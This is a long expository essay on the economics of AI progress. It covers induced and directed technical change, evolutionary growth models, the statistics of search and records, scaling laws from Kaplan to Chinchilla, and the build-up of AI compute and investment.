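Both numbers are highly uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. That figure depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published estimates, so it is not a probability of acceleration. The comparison between the requirements is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, but published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more.

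The staff figures mostly describe the period since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate comes from the prices of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's objection. It is compatible with the September calibration, because Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop at the current level of automation, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends in automation and efficiency continued.

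### Which kind of improvement firms look for

These models forecast the pace of progress but reveal little about its direction. The standard economic theory of direction began with *The Theory of Wages* (1932), in which the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes relatively expensive, firms look for inventions that use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. If chips became scarce, laboratories would turn their research towards methods that need less compute.

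The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter objected in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that a firm wants to reduce its total cost and has no reason to care which input it saves. A million dollars off the chip bill is worth as much as a million off the wage bill. High wages are no reason to prefer a labour-saving invention unless such inventions are easier to find or would save more money.

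Hicks's idea partly holds, because the incentive to save an input depends on how much is spent on it. Suppose a laboratory spends 80 million dollars on compute and 20 million on staff. A method that cuts compute use by 10 per cent saves 8 million, while one that cuts staff time by 10 per cent saves 2 million, so compute is the better target if both methods are equally hard to find. If the price of chips then doubles and the laboratory must keep all its chips, its compute bill and the value of a 10 per cent saving both double. If it can manage with half as many chips, neither changes. The effect of a shortage on this incentive therefore depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one.

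The economist Daron Acemoglu built this dependence into a general theory in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). Inventors who want to maximise profit respond to a price effect, which draws them towards technologies that make scarce inputs more productive, because what those inputs produce sells for more. They also respond to a market-size effect, which draws them towards technologies for abundant inputs, because more users will buy them. If $K$ and $L$ are the supplies of compute and labour, the profit from making compute more productive, relative to that from making labour more productive, varies with

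$$\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

at a given state of technology. Suppose the supply of compute halves. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, the price effect dominates, and improvements to compute become twice as profitable relative to improvements to labour. If $\sigma$ is 2, the market-size effect dominates and their relative profitability falls by about 30 per cent.

The bottleneck dispute therefore affects the direction of research as well as its pace. Whitfill and Wu's estimates concern inputs to research rather than to ordinary production. If they carried over, a $\sigma$ near zero would imply that a chip shortage shifts research strongly towards saving compute, while a $\sigma$ of 2.58 would imply a shift away from saving compute. Even a forecaster who knows that chips will be scarce and that laboratories are rational can't tell which way their research will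 go without a better estimate of $\sigma$.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that directed technical change may already have shaped AI. Many known algorithmic gains work best in large training runs, perhaps because laboratories expected compute to keep growing and had no reason to look for methods that suit small runs. If compute were limited for a long time, researchers might find such methods, as some academic groups do now. Cunningham and colleagues leave a formal model of this to future work. The bias toward large runs could also arise without foresight, because laboratories that keep enlarging their training runs will retain whichever methods work at the larger size.

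## The search-and-selection model and the laws it yields

Research can drift towards one kind of method without anyone planning it, and the American economists Winter and Nelson simulated a whole economy that drifts in this way. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) describes firms that seek profit without maximising it. Each firm has routines, which are the techniques and decision rules it uses at a given time, and sometimes searches for better ones. Winter and Nelson had developed the growth model with Herbert Schuette in *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model* (1976), and most later evolutionary models of growth descend from it.

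### The simulated economy

In the model described in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 1995), all firms make the same product, and each uses a single technique that fixes how much labour and capital a unit of output requires. A firm searches for another technique only if its return on capital falls below 16 per cent. Chance then determines whether it looks for an undiscovered technique or tries to copy another firm's.

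The probability that a firm finds an undiscovered technique falls linearly with the technique's technological distance from its own. A firm that imitates is most likely to copy the technique that already accounts for the largest share of output. In both cases the firm estimates the technique's return, with some error, and switches only if it expects to earn more than it does now. Profits left after dividends and depreciation pay for new capital, so profitable firms grow and loss-makers shrink. Newcomers also search, and one that finds a technique with an expected return above 16 per cent has a one-in-four chance of entering the market.

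Wages depend on how much labour the firms want, and they influence the direction of technical change. Suppose a firm sells 100 dollars of output a year, pays 50 in wages and uses 250 dollars of capital. Leaving depreciation aside, it earns 20 per cent and doesn't search. Then wages rise by a quarter, its return drops to 15 per cent, and it starts searching. It finds a technique that needs 20 per cent less labour but 25 per cent more capital. At the old wage, the firm would have rejected this technique because it would have earned only 19.2 per cent. At the new wage it earns 16 per cent, so the firm adopts it.

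Higher wages made the firm search and changed which of the techniques it found were worth keeping, but the firm was not trying to save labour. If this happens across the economy, capital per worker rises, much as Hicks's theory of induced innovation predicts, even though no firm has aimed its research at saving the more expensive input. So if many compute-saving methods appeared after a chip shortage, that would not be enough to show that laboratories had set out to save compute.

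### What the simulation matched

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow used US figures for 1909 to 1949 to separate growth due to more capital per worker from growth due to technical change. Winter and Nelson found that their simulated series for output, capital, labour and wages resembled his in broad qualitative terms. They ran the model 16 times, with a high and a low setting for each of four parameters. Technical change was faster when firms could search further from their current technique, and slower when firms had to pay out more in dividends. More emphasis on imitation made the market less concentrated.

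The match is weak evidence for the model. Winter and Nelson had calibrated the model to the same US data, and the 16 per cent threshold was arbitrary. Silverberg and Verspagen add that the match rests on one dataset from before the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. Windrum (2004) points out in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models* that conventional growth models could reproduce the same aggregate series equally well. The early modellers also rarely checked how much their results depended on the settings they chose.

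A good fit is no stronger evidence for the conventional theory. Silverberg and Verspagen cite a long line of work showing that a single production function for the whole economy can fit the data well even when firms differ so much that no such function exists. The simulation does support Winter and Nelson's modest claim that economists could not dismiss an evolutionary theory on the grounds that it fails to explain the economy as a whole.

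The results for individual firms are more distinctive. According to Windrum, the simulation links firms' success at innovation to a skewed distribution of firm sizes and to market shares that vary over time. A model with one representative firm cannot describe either. In other simulations in the book, productive firms earn more, which makes further success more likely, so an industry whose firms start out equal tends to become concentrated. For AI, this is a reason to watch the gap between leading and lagging laboratories as well as the frontier.

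The firms in the 1982 model never learn to search better. In a later experiment that Windrum describes, Murat Yildizoglu let some firms adjust their research budgets based on their own and their rivals' results. The other firms always spent a fixed share of profit. The firms that adjusted tended to take over the market. Selection may therefore favour firms that behave more like the rational investors of the Jones law, though Yildizoglu's firms learned their spending rules by trial and error rather than calculating them from known payoffs.

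### Why copying runs out

Many evolutionary economists describe selection with an equation from biology. Let $x_i$ be the share of output that firms make with technique $i$, and let $f_i$ be the technique's fitness, here the growth rate that its profits can finance. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average fitness, weighted by output. Techniques that do better than average gain share and the rest lose it. If each $f_i$ is constant, the average changes at the rate

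$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_i x_i f_i^2 - \bar f^{\,2},$$

which is the variance of fitness. This is the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.

Suppose half of an industry uses a technique that grows by 10 per cent a year and the other half uses one that grows by 30 per cent. The average growth rate is 20 per cent and initially rises by 1 percentage point a year. Once the better technique has nine-tenths of the market, the average is 28 per cent and rises by only about a third of a point a year. The average stops rising when everyone uses the better technique.

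Copying can therefore produce rapid progress when laboratories differ widely, but it makes them more alike, which leaves less to gain from further copying. Over longer periods, the pace depends on how quickly new trials improve on the current best.

### The best of many trials

The simplest assumption is that trials are independent draws from one distribution of quality and that researchers keep the best. How fast the best result improves then depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how common very good results are.

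In a Pareto distribution with tail exponent $\alpha$ and a minimum of 1, the probability that a trial exceeds $x$ is $x^{-\alpha}$. Among $n$ trials, the expected number better than $x$ is $n x^{-\alpha}$. The best result usually lies near the level at which this number is 1, so

$$x_n \approx n^{1/\alpha}.$$

With an exponent of 2, the best result grows as the square root of the number of trials, and a hundredfold rise in trials multiplies it by ten. In an exponential distribution with mean $m$, very good results are much rarer. The probability of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-x/m}$, and the same reasoning gives

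$$x_n \approx m\ln n.$$

A hundredfold rise in trials now adds $m\ln 100$, or about 4.6 times the mean, whether researchers go from 100 trials to 10,000 or from 10,000 to a million.

The number of records, meaning trials that beat everything before them, doesn't depend on the distribution at all, provided ties don't occur. The best of the first $k$ trials is equally likely to be any of them, so the $k$th trial is a record with probability $1/k$. The expected number of records in $n$ trials is

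$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1n \approx \ln n + 0.58.$$

For 1,000 trials this comes to about 7.5, counting the first trial, which is always a record.

| Trials | Typical best, Pareto tail with exponent 2 | Typical best, exponential tail with mean 1 | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

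After 1,000 trials, there is an even chance that none of the next 1,000 will set a record. A team that runs the same number of experiments every year should therefore expect longer and longer waits between records. If the cumulative number of trials triples each year, about 1.1 records arrive every year, indefinitely. As in the Jones law, a steady rate of discovery requires growing effort.

To predict how much larger the best result will be, a forecaster has to know the shape of the distribution's tail, but the results that reveal it are rare. The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful for AI. Researchers usually modify the best design they have, so a success improves the starting point for later trials, and records can come faster than the formula implies. AI systems that propose and test their own variants would raise the number of trials, but the gain from extra trials also depends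 on the tail.

### Random search and planned research on the same curve

Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) uses this kind of search to explain a puzzle in American data. Over four decades, the number of people employed in industrial research rose sharply, but the number of patents each year stayed roughly constant and productivity growth did not accelerate. In Kortum's model, researchers draw new techniques at random and patent those that beat the best existing ones. As the best techniques improve, each draw is less likely to beat them, so a growing number of researchers can produce a constant number of patents. If the distribution is Pareto, productivity growth is proportional to growth in the accumulated stock of research.

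The connection with the Jones law takes one line of algebra. Let $K$ be the total number of trials so far and $I$ the number per year, so that $dK/dt = I$. With a Pareto tail the best technique is $A = K^{1/\alpha}$. Differentiating, and replacing $K$ with $A^{\alpha}$, gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\frac{I}{K} = \frac{1}{\alpha}A^{-\alpha}I.$$

This is the Jones law with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = \alpha$. The return to research is $1/\alpha$, so a tail exponent of 2 gives a return of 0.5.

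A laboratory with perfect foresight can follow the same curve. Suppose it knows every possible improvement and makes the cheapest first, and each doubling of efficiency costs four times as much as the one before. After many doublings, efficiency is proportional to the square root of total spending. Someone who saw only spending and efficiency could not tell this laboratory from one that drew ideas at random from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2.

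Some of the software estimates look odd under this interpretation. Tadepalli's central return of 1.89 for language models would imply a tail exponent of about 0.53, and a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average. More likely, later trials start from better designs, or part of the measured gain came from something other than the research effort in the denominator.

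In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones dropped the Pareto assumption and treated new ideas as combinations of existing ingredients. Each recipe either includes or leaves out each of $N$ ingredients, so there are $2^N$ possible recipes. If their quality has an exponential tail with scale $m$, the quality of the best recipe is about $m\ln(2^N)$, or $0.69\,mN$. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million and doubles the quality of the best one. Exponential growth in the number of ingredients therefore gives exponential growth in the quality of the best recipe, even though extremely good recipes are rare.

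Jones assumed that researchers can find the best of all the recipes their ingredients allow. Even 100 ingredients allow about $10^{30}$ recipes, so laboratories that need a training run to judge each one can test only a tiny fraction of them. For AI, his result depends on whether researchers can reject most recipes without a full test.

Luck is also harder to see in a system with many parts. The number of records in 1,000 trials averages 7.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, or about a third of the average. But if a system has 100 parts and researchers run 1,000 independent trials on each, the expected total is about 749 records, with a standard deviation of only 24, or 3 per cent. The total would rise almost smoothly, even though no engineer could say which experiment would succeed next.

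Strategic interaction can also smooth a trend. Windrum mentions a suggestion that Moore's law, in the version where chips' processing capability doubles every 18 months, was partly self-fulfilling. On this account, chip-makers took the doubling as a yardstick, feared that their rivals would achieve it, and spent whatever they needed to keep up.

A smooth rise in AI capability therefore fits both models. Kortum's model includes both planning and trial, since the expected return determines how much research people do and chance determines what they find. A forecaster could be right to predict the pace of AI progress from research budgets without being able to tell what the next improvement will be.

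### How tightly the parts fit together

In the Jones law, $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, but the law does not explain why $\beta$ is higher for some technologies than for others. *Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) derives an explanation from the technology's design.

Their model technology has many components, each with its own cost. At every attempt, chance picks a component and assigns new costs to it and to the $d-1$ others with which it interacts. The engineers keep the change only if the total cost of this cluster falls. After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology follows

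$$C \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)},$$

where $t$ is the number of attempts and $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The reason is that a redesign must come out well for all $d$ components together. The chance of cutting the cluster's cost to a small fraction $x$ of its original level is roughly proportional to $x^{\gamma d}$, which shrinks quickly as $d$ rises.

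When $\gamma = 1$, a thousandfold increase in attempts cuts the cost by a factor of a thousand if every component stands alone ($d = 1$), but only by a factor of ten if each change affects three components ($d = 3$).

Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so this is again the Jones law, with $\beta = \gamma d$ and attempts as the research input. If attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production, it also gives the experience curve, which forecasters have used for many other products. When some components interact with more parts than others, a few can become bottlenecks that limit the whole design. Costs may then stay flat for long periods and drop suddenly, even if research effort is constant.

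Under this model, methods for separating the parts of a design may matter more than any one improvement to a part. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, make a similar argument about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They borrow the biological idea of a deconstraint, a process that lets one part of an organism adjust automatically when another changes. Their examples from deep learning include programs that tune a network's settings and AutoGrad, software that calculates how each adjustable number in a network affects its error. With AutoGrad, researchers can alter a network without deriving new training equations by hand.

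In McNerney and colleagues' terms, such tools lower $d$. If $d$ fell from 3 to 2, a thousandfold increase in attempts would cut cost by a factor of 32 instead of 10. But nobody has measured $d$ for frontier AI models, and Kaznatcheev and Kording call their own account qualitative. Their argument may help explain why deep learning improved so quickly, but it doesn't provide an exponent for a forecast.

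### Paradigms, trajectories and lock-in

These laws concern the pace of progress. The main evolutionary account of its direction is the economist Giovanni Dosi's *Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories* (1982). Dosi defined a paradigm as a shared pattern for solving a chosen set of problems, using particular scientific principles and materials, and a trajectory as the path of ordinary improvement within a paradigm. A paradigm shapes which problems engineers think are worth solving and what they count as progress, and it leaves them largely unaware of alternatives. For example, engineers who build radios from valves try to make the valves smaller and more reliable, but this work cannot produce a transistor.

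People with this kind of narrow vision can still be competent and purposeful. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, cite Bernard de Mandeville, who wrote in 1714 about the design of the warship, among the most sophisticated machines of his day. Mandeville credited its excellence to many generations of designers, none much cleverer than the others. Each improved on earlier designs and learned from earlier mistakes, without surveying every ship that could have been built.

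A forecaster can therefore extend a trajectory with some confidence, at least in its direction, while the paradigm lasts. Prices can still influence which problems engineers tackle first. But a new paradigm may come from science outside the field, and forecasters can't predict its date from the old trajectory.

An established design may also last because a technology can become more valuable as more people adopt it, an effect W. Brian Arthur (1989) analysed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Suppose people choose between two technologies, A and B, in random order, and half naturally prefer each. The natural preference is worth 2 units to each person, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its larger following adds more than 2 units, so even people who naturally prefer B choose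 A, and everyone does so from then on. Until either technology gets that far ahead, the lead moves up and down like a running total of coin tosses, so one is certain to win eventually, but nobody can tell in advance which.

In the selection equation, fitness now depends on market share, so Fisher's theorem no longer holds. Average fitness need not rise to a maximum, and the better technology may lose. Laboratories could face a similar situation if chips, software and researchers' skills all adapt to one kind of network, because every later experiment with that kind would cost less than one with an alternative.

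Lock-in can occur even when every adopter chooses rationally, as in Arthur's model, where each takes the best option available when they arrive. Mokyr (1998), in *Science, Technology, and Knowledge*, makes the general point that a choice can be rational given what people know and still put them on a path to a worse result. Evidence that AI researchers have stuck with an early design would therefore count against far-sighted, coordinated choice, but each laboratory could still have chosen rationally.

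Some economists doubt that inferior technologies stay locked in. Mokyr cites Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who expect a rational market to choose the better technology if left alone. A company that knew B would eventually be much better could subsidise its first users and recover the money later. This reply works only if somebody knows or can estimate how good B would become. When research is deeply uncertain, there may be too little evidence for an untried design to attract the subsidy. Mokyr also notes Ulrich Witt's argument that unforeseen new variants can always upset an established state, so lock-in needn't be permanent.

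Path dependence also limits Friedman's argument that firms behave as if they maximised profits. Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, observes that if an industry's history determines which of several equilibria it reaches, its practices can be optimal only in a local and short-sighted sense.

### Variation with a purpose

AI researchers use theories and each other's papers to decide how to alter their networks, rather than altering them at random, and they drop most of their ideas before testing them. This looks like a serious difficulty for a model built on trial and error.

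Kaznatcheev and Kording raise the objection themselves, and answer that an evolutionary analysis needs only variation, inheritance and differences in survival, much like Brey's three core principles. They find all three in the papers researchers present each year at the main machine-learning conferences. They add that even in biology, random changes in genes do not produce random changes in bodies. For example, blood vessels grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen, so a mutation that enlarges a muscle doesn't require a second mutation to supply it with blood. Mokyr likewise allows the innovations in a Darwinian model to be wholly or only partly random.

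Nelson came to think that he and Winter had played down human understanding in their early work. In *Where Are We Now on an Evolutionary Theory of Economic Growth* (2005), he calls efforts to innovate "far from completely blind". He writes that strong knowledge helps people tell promising paths from dead ends, check along the way whether a path is a good one, and judge a new practice once they have adopted it. It also lets them do much of the searching "offline", with calculations, models and pilot plants, before they commit themselves. He expects fields with such knowledge to progress much faster than fields without it. In AI, small training runs serve the same purpose as pilot plants.

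Suppose researchers know enough to reliably discard the worst 90 per cent of their ideas before testing any. The top tenth of a Pareto distribution has the same tail exponent as the whole, so each test is now equivalent to ten tests of unscreened ideas. With an exponent of 2, the best result after any given number of tests is about 3.2 times as good as before, but a hundredfold rise in tests still multiplies it by ten. Screening of a fixed quality therefore raises the level of technology without changing the growth law. If the screening improved, so that researchers could discard the worst 99 per cent of ideas the next year and the worst 99.9 per cent the year after, progress would speed up without any increase in testing.

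The drawback of this defence is that if variants can be as well aimed as one likes, selection theory fits every possible history of AI, even one in which laboratories know the best option beforehand and test it only as a formality. To predict anything, the theory must limit how much innovators can foresee. Nelson (2017), in *Economics from an Evolutionary Perspective*, proposes such a limit: new things almost always turn out differently from what the innovator had in mind, and people can learn how well they work only by using them.

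A laboratory could test this claim by comparing how its researchers ranked their ideas beforehand with how the ideas turned out. Outsiders can rarely do this, because published papers mostly report ideas that worked and seldom record how promising the researchers had expected them to be.

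## Scaling laws and the build-up of computing power, 2020–2026

A laboratory can partly forecast the result of training a large language model before paying for it. It trains many small models, fits a scaling law to their errors, and extends the formula to the largest model it can afford. Investors in most new technologies have no comparable forecast, so the growth of AI computing since 2020 is the strongest case for explaining AI progress as deliberate investment.

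### Estimating a model's error in advance

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If it gives the correct token a probability of $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions, but no model can reach zero on ordinary text because writers are not fully predictable.

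The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, divided the loss into three parts:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss added by the model's limited size, the second is the loss added by limited training, and $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have. The exponents are unrelated to the $\beta$ of the Jones law. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and chose the constants that best fit the results.

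Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model must read less text. At the best split,

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}},$$

which means that another 1 per cent of parameters would lower the loss by as much as another 1 per cent of data. A cost-minimising laboratory divides money between chips and staff by the same rule. It follows that the best size grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $C$ is training compute. In practice the two exponents are nearly equal, so, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. It is about 20.

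DeepMind's own model Gopher provides a budget to work through. It had 280 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, which took between $5\times10^{23}$ and $6\times10^{23}$ operations. Take $E=1.7$, $A=B=400$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$, which are rounded versions of the published fit. For roughly the same compute, the formula gives:

| Split of the budget | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
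|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 2.00 |
| A quarter of the size | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| The formula's optimum | 33 billion | 2.9 trillion | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little data. With these constants, a budget about a quarter as large would have matched Gopher's loss if it had been divided well between model size and data. The formula also shows that a planner doesn't need to find the exact optimum, since the last two rows differ by less than 0.01. This tolerance is useful because estimates of the optimum vary. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods of fitting their data gave optimal sizes of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for this budget. The estimate also depends on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula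 to a different collection of web pages and arrived at 70 billion.

A laboratory can also predict loss from compute alone. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form $L(C)=aC^{b}+c$ to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of code that was not in the model's training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. A hundred pilot models of that size would use at most 1 per cent as much compute as the final run, so they could inform a very large purchase for a small fraction of its price. But OpenAI chose to publish this one success, and laboratories have little reason to publish forecasts that failed.

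The DeepMind formula has done less well in later tests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that it fits the original data well but predicts less accurately as the gap in compute between the pilot models and the target model widens. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement formula. On one large set of training runs, the new formula cut extrapolation error by about two-thirds for larger models and by more than half for larger amounts of data, but it hardly improved the most distant forecasts.

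### Two years of planning with the wrong law

Before DeepMind's work, laboratories relied on a scaling law from OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. It advised training very large models on relatively little data and stopping well before they had learned all they could. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind's later figures imply increasing both about 3.2 times.

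| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The early models in the table follow the general advice, but not the formula. MT-NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. If GPT-3 was the right starting point, the 2020 law implied about 365 billion parameters and nearly 400 billion tokens for MT-NLG. Its developers instead tripled the parameters and used slightly less data. They may have had practical reasons, but 300 billion tokens looks more like a convention than the result of a calculation, similar to the customary mark-ups in Alchian's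 account of imitation.

Researchers have given different explanations for the error in the 2020 fit. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the parameters. Laboratories usually lower this rate towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team gave every model the same long schedule and took some of their losses from partway through, when the rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so training on less data looked worse than it was, which distorted the estimate of how to balance model size and data.

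Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the mistaken law on two datasets and found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential to correcting it. They traced the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team counted the last layer's computation, how long it warmed up each model at a low learning rate, and how it tuned the training settings at different model sizes. After they corrected these, their results agreed closely with DeepMind's. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead attributes the discrepancy to the small size of the models and the omission of embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. Embeddings make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving them out exaggerates how fast the best model size grows with computing power.

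These explanations all involve distortions that change with scale. A curve fitted to small models includes such a distortion, so a forecast based on that curve will include it even at sizes where it no longer applies.

DeepMind tested its correction by training Chinchilla, a smaller model than Gopher, with the same compute. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale, but they had predicted that Chinchilla would do better.

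A rational-choice model predicts that laboratories will spend according to the production function they believe is correct. They mostly did, but that function was wrong, so they wasted much of their compute. Rational choice can still explain their spending, but an observer who forecast results by assuming that laboratories were using their budgets optimally would have been wrong for two years.

Competition did not expose the mistake either. Selection depends on differences between models, and because every leading model was trained on about one token per parameter, none had the advantage that would have revealed a better ratio. A team corrected the mistake by predicting which of two designs would perform better and then building that one. This favours deliberate choice over blind trial as an explanation, though the choice of 300 billion tokens still looks like imitation.

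Both rules are now out of date. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now train small models on far more data than this, because small models are cheaper to use. A firm that expects many users has good reason to spend more on training to reach the same loss with a smaller model.

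### The growth of compute and of capital spending

The compute used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, a four- to fivefold rise each year, according to O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Costs rose more slowly because computing became cheaper. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* cites an estimate that training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year from 2016 to 2023. If that growth continued, training a single model would cost about 60 billion dollars in 2030 and nearly 6 trillion in 2035. The article treats the 2035 figure as implausible. A forecast that extends the compute trend therefore also assumes that the rising costs will continue to be funded.

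Capital spending covers much more than training, since data centres also run models for customers. In March 2025 Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of an economic model, described 10 per cent of world output as roughly 50 times current investment in computing, which implies that this investment was about 0.2 per cent of output, or around 200 billion dollars a year. The same year OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to invest 500 billion dollars in data centres over four years. By February 2026 AI developers had announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe as a bet that computing power will remain important.

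Firms financed the build-up in different ways, and the difference matters for both models. In Winter and Nelson's simulation, firms buy new capital out of past profits, so a firm grows because its techniques have already succeeded. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could finance much of their construction from profits, but those profits came mainly from advertising, software, shopping and cloud services, so they were not evidence that AI would repay the spending. OpenAI had no such business. Stargate's initial equity funders included the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, which invested in expectation of returns that OpenAI had yet to earn.

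### What the spending responded to

Firms might have spent on computing power because earlier AI investments had paid off, because they expected later ones to, or because their rivals were spending. The scaling laws measured the return on that spending as a reduction in loss, a model's prediction error, rather than in money. Stargate's 500 billion dollars was many times OpenAI's annual revenue in 2025, so its backers cannot have been relying on past earnings alone.

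Expected returns better explain commitments on that scale. Wachter and Wachter use investment data and a model that allows for rare productivity booms to infer what growth investors must expect from AI. This method, which economists call revealed preference, starts with what a firm is willing to pay and works back to the lowest chance of success that would justify the price.

The method cannot test whether firms invest rationally, because it assumes that they do. An economist who infers firms' expectations from their spending can also mistake fear of losing customers to a rival for optimism about AI. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100 billion dollars equally, and each can build a data centre for 40 billion. If neither builds, each earns 50. If only one builds, it takes 95 of the market and keeps 55 after costs, leaving its rival with 5. If both build, they split the market equally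 again and keep 10 each. Each company earns more by building, whether or not the other does, so both build even though the market hasn't grown.

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 of a race to train ever larger models, so researchers at one of the laboratories thought that rivalry mattered. We can't tell from total spending how much rivalry affected investment, because all the large firms increased their investment together. Better evidence would come from a firm whose demand forecasts fell while its rivals kept building. Expected returns were probably the main influence if the firm cut its own plans, but it was probably responding to its rivals if it carried on.

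### How much a perfect planner would spend

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, calculates the optimal level of world investment in AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a planner who divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research to maximise the present value of people's consumption. In the default version, the planner knows how AI will develop.

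Research makes hardware and software more efficient according to the Jones law, up to physical limits. Better hardware helps only new purchases, while better software also improves chips already in use. The planner then splits the available compute between training models and running them. The share of work tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of the compute used to train the largest model. If automation starts to spread at $10^{30}$ operations and covers every task at $10^{36}$, a model trained with $10^{33}$ operations can do half of the tasks not yet automated at the start. Automated workers add to output, which pays for more compute.

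GATE also makes rapid expansion expensive. Building a chip factory takes about two years, and specialised equipment is scarce. If $x$ is the year's addition to the stock of compute as a proportion of the existing stock, each unit costs

$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x}$$

times its normal price, where $a$ and $\chi$ determine how steeply costs rise. With $a=1$ and $\chi=3$, adding 10 per cent to the stock costs 10 per cent more per unit. Adding 100 per cent makes each unit 2.3 times as expensive, and adding 300 per cent makes it seven times as expensive.

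Even so, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 at 25 trillion dollars, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the whole Stargate commitment. The figure is so high because the world's workers earn about 50 trillion dollars a year. If AI could eventually do all their work, reaching that point even a few years sooner would justify vast spending.

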